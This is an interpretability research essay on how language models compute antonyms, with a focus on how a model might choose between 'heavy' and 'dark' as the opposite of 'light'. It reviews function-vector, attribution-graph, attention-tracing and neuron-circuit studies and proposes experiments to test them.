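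A researcher could test whether one vector is enough for both senses of "light" by using the antonym vector from GPT-J, which also works in ordinary sentences. With the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', adding the vector raised the share of completions containing the listed antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%. The test would put "The suitcase is light" or "The room is light" before that prompt, with "light" as x, and add the same vector each time. If the model answered "heavy" for the suitcase and "dark" for the room, the one vector would be enough for both senses.

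Another approach would be to build one vector from weight and size pairs and another from colour pairs, then test how well each works in place of the other. This transfer test would be more informative than comparing the vectors' directions, which would not show whether they work differently. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Nadaf also found that, once the task was known, the similarity of two vectors added almost nothing to predictions of how well one would replace the other.

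The example pairs also need checking. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) illustrates the antonym relation with "new : old" and "short : long", but "old" also contrasts with "young", and "short" with "tall". A vector built from many lists of such pairs should average out any preference for one kind of contrast, unless most of the lists share it.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

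In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes 'The opposite of "small" is' in English, French and Chinese. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that has 30 million features. They drew graphs of how these features influenced each other and the answer, then tested the graphs by changing feature activations in the original model. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

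"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes how a model computes the opposite of "small" in three parts: an operation (finding an antonym), an operand ("small") and a language. To test whether the parts are separate, the researchers replaced the features for one part at a time with features from another prompt.

| Part replaced | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | antonym to synonym | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
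| Operand | "small" to "hot" | an opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | one language to another | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the three languages share part of the computation.

The synonym swap, however, required an unusually strong intervention. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their natural activation, and the swap started to work at about four times. The threshold was similar in all three languages, as expected if they share the operation. But an intervention that strong may push the model into a state it never reaches by itself, so the swap is better evidence of what the features can do than of what they normally do.

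The overlap between languages also depends on how one counts it. Of the 27 features grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, which keep just the features with the most influence on the answer. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic reports that the same core features activate in each language, which fits the first count but leaves out the second.

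Anyone comparing "heavy" with "dark" would also have to choose between counting all active features and counting only influential ones. Counting all of them could cause a false merge, because features for "light" that don't distinguish its senses are active in both cases. If only influential features count, a shared feature that just missed the cutoff on one of the prompts could cause a false split.

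### What "small" and "hot" leave untested

The opposite of "small" is "large" or "big", which mean nearly the same thing, so the prompt doesn't require the model to choose between senses. "Hot" does have a second partner, "mild", when it describes a sauce, but the prompt gave no cue for that sense.

The method for selecting features made the second sense even less likely to appear. Many features seemed to respond just to the words "small" and "hot". Lindsey and colleagues kept those with the most influence on the expected antonym, and describe them as capturing the size of "small" and the heat of "hot". This method would have dropped any spiciness features that "hot" activated, because they would have had little influence on "cold". The resulting operand therefore covers only the part of the model's representation of "hot" that contrasts with "cold".

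For an ambiguous word, the operand may need to be split into the word and its sense. The three-part account would probably still hold, since the swaps show that the operation and the language can vary separately from the operand. But the swaps don't show whether the sense of "light" is fixed in the operand before the operation begins or whether the operand and the operation interact.

Researchers could test this with translation, because other languages often use separate words for the senses of one English word. French uses "léger" for a light suitcase and "clair" for a light colour. A researcher could take the influential features at "léger" and insert them at "light" in a neutral English prompt, then do the same with "clair". If the first set produced "heavy" and the second produced "dark", the features would carry the sense across languages without a noun in the English prompt to supply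 it. Both French words have other senses, so the French prompts would still need a cue to the intended one.

### The missing attention step

The graphs left out an important step. The "antonym" features help turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend, but the method treated the attention pattern as fixed. Lindsey and colleagues call this a concrete counterexample that shows a weakness in their approach.

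Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head's attention from one position to another depends on the features at both, so they split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. On the French version of the prompt, a few heads connected "small" to "large".

Weakening the "opposite" features at the attending position made "grand" much less likely. The model began to predict "petit" itself and words such as "peu" and "faible", which Kamath and colleagues describe as synonyms. Weakening the "adjective" features at the attended word had a similar but smaller effect.

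This suggests that two partners might share the mechanism that directs attention to the word. "Light" is an adjective in both "The suitcase is light" and "The room is light", so the "adjective" features should direct attention to it equally. The difference between "heavy" and "dark" would then have to come from what the heads copy from the word, or from other components. The French prompt doesn't test this, because it involves only one opposite.

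The antonym-heads post analyzed weights to show what a head would write if it attended to a word, while Kamath and colleagues traced part of the reason it attends. Explaining how a model chooses between partners requires both. The same heads could attend to "light" for the same reasons in both senses and still write different opposites, because the vector at "light" differs between the senses.

### Neurons for words and for axes of contrast

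In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the multilingual study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own MLP neurons instead of trained features. They used 54 prompts to ask for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages.

They estimated each neuron's contribution with a gradient-based method, then looked for neurons that contributed more to some prompts than to others. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a neuron contributes more to a random prompt from one group than to a random prompt from outside it. A value of 1 means it always does, 0.5 means there is no difference, and 0 means it always contributes less. They examined neurons that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

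Hundreds of neurons strongly distinguished the languages. Tens distinguished the six words, which the study calls concepts, or the three axes of contrast (size, speed and temperature), which it calls attributes. One neuron in layer 14, whose automatic description mentions "largest" and "biggest", contributed about 1% of the total on size prompts and nothing on the others. Another neuron in the same layer did the same for temperature.

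No single neuron represented the antonym relation in every prompt. The neuron whose description came closest responds to "tokens suggesting duality or contrast", but it contributed nothing on size prompts and contributed negatively on speed prompts.

This result is weak evidence against a shared operation for producing opposites. Arora and colleagues treated attention patterns as fixed, as Lindsey and colleagues did, and included only MLP neurons in their circuits. If attention heads carry the operation, as the work on function vectors suggests, this method would miss most of it.

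### Words, answers and axes

The neurons for axes matter most for ambiguous words. "Big" contrasts with "small" only in size, but "light" can contrast with "heavy" in weight or "dark" in brightness, so the model needs the cue to determine the axis. If neurons for weight and brightness exist, they are natural candidates for the components that determine whether the model produces "heavy" or "dark".

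The six words can't show this, because each has one expected answer and one axis. A neuron that responds to "big" in the question therefore looks the same as one that makes "small" more likely as the answer. One of the neurons that best identified "big" was in layer 27 of a 32-layer model, and its description refers to phrases that denote something small, so it may well be the kind that makes "small" more likely. The axis neurons have a similar problem, since the size prompts are just those that contain "big" or "small".

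An ambiguous word can separate the three explanations:

| Question word | Noun | Axis | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | suitcase | weight | heavy |
| heavy | suitcase | weight | light |
| light | room | brightness | dark |
| dark | room | brightness | light |

A neuron for the weight axis should contribute in the first two rows. A neuron for "light" as the question word should contribute in the first and third rows, and one for "light" as the answer in the second and fourth. The noun "suitcase" also appears only in the first two rows, so the test needs both several nouns for each axis and the control prompts that replace the adjective with "new".

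It would also need a different measure. Arora and colleagues traced contributions to the sum of the five highest logits. This avoids having to pick a contrast partner, but it can hide how the model chooses between two. If "heavy" and "dark" are both in the top five, a neuron that adds 1 to the logit for "heavy" and subtracts 1 from the logit for "dark" contributes 0 to the sum, just as head B's two scores cancelled out when averaged. A neuron that raises every logit equally also increases the sum, even though it has no effect on the answer. Tracing "heavy" and "dark" separately would avoid both problems.

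The last step would be to change the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues did this for questions about state capitals, and scaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 examples. For "light", a researcher could suppress the weight neurons and strengthen the brightness neurons while the model processes the suitcase prompt. If the answer changed from "heavy" to "dark", that would show the axis neurons help choose the partner. If the model gave another opposite on the weight axis, or stopped giving opposites, these neurons would have some other role.
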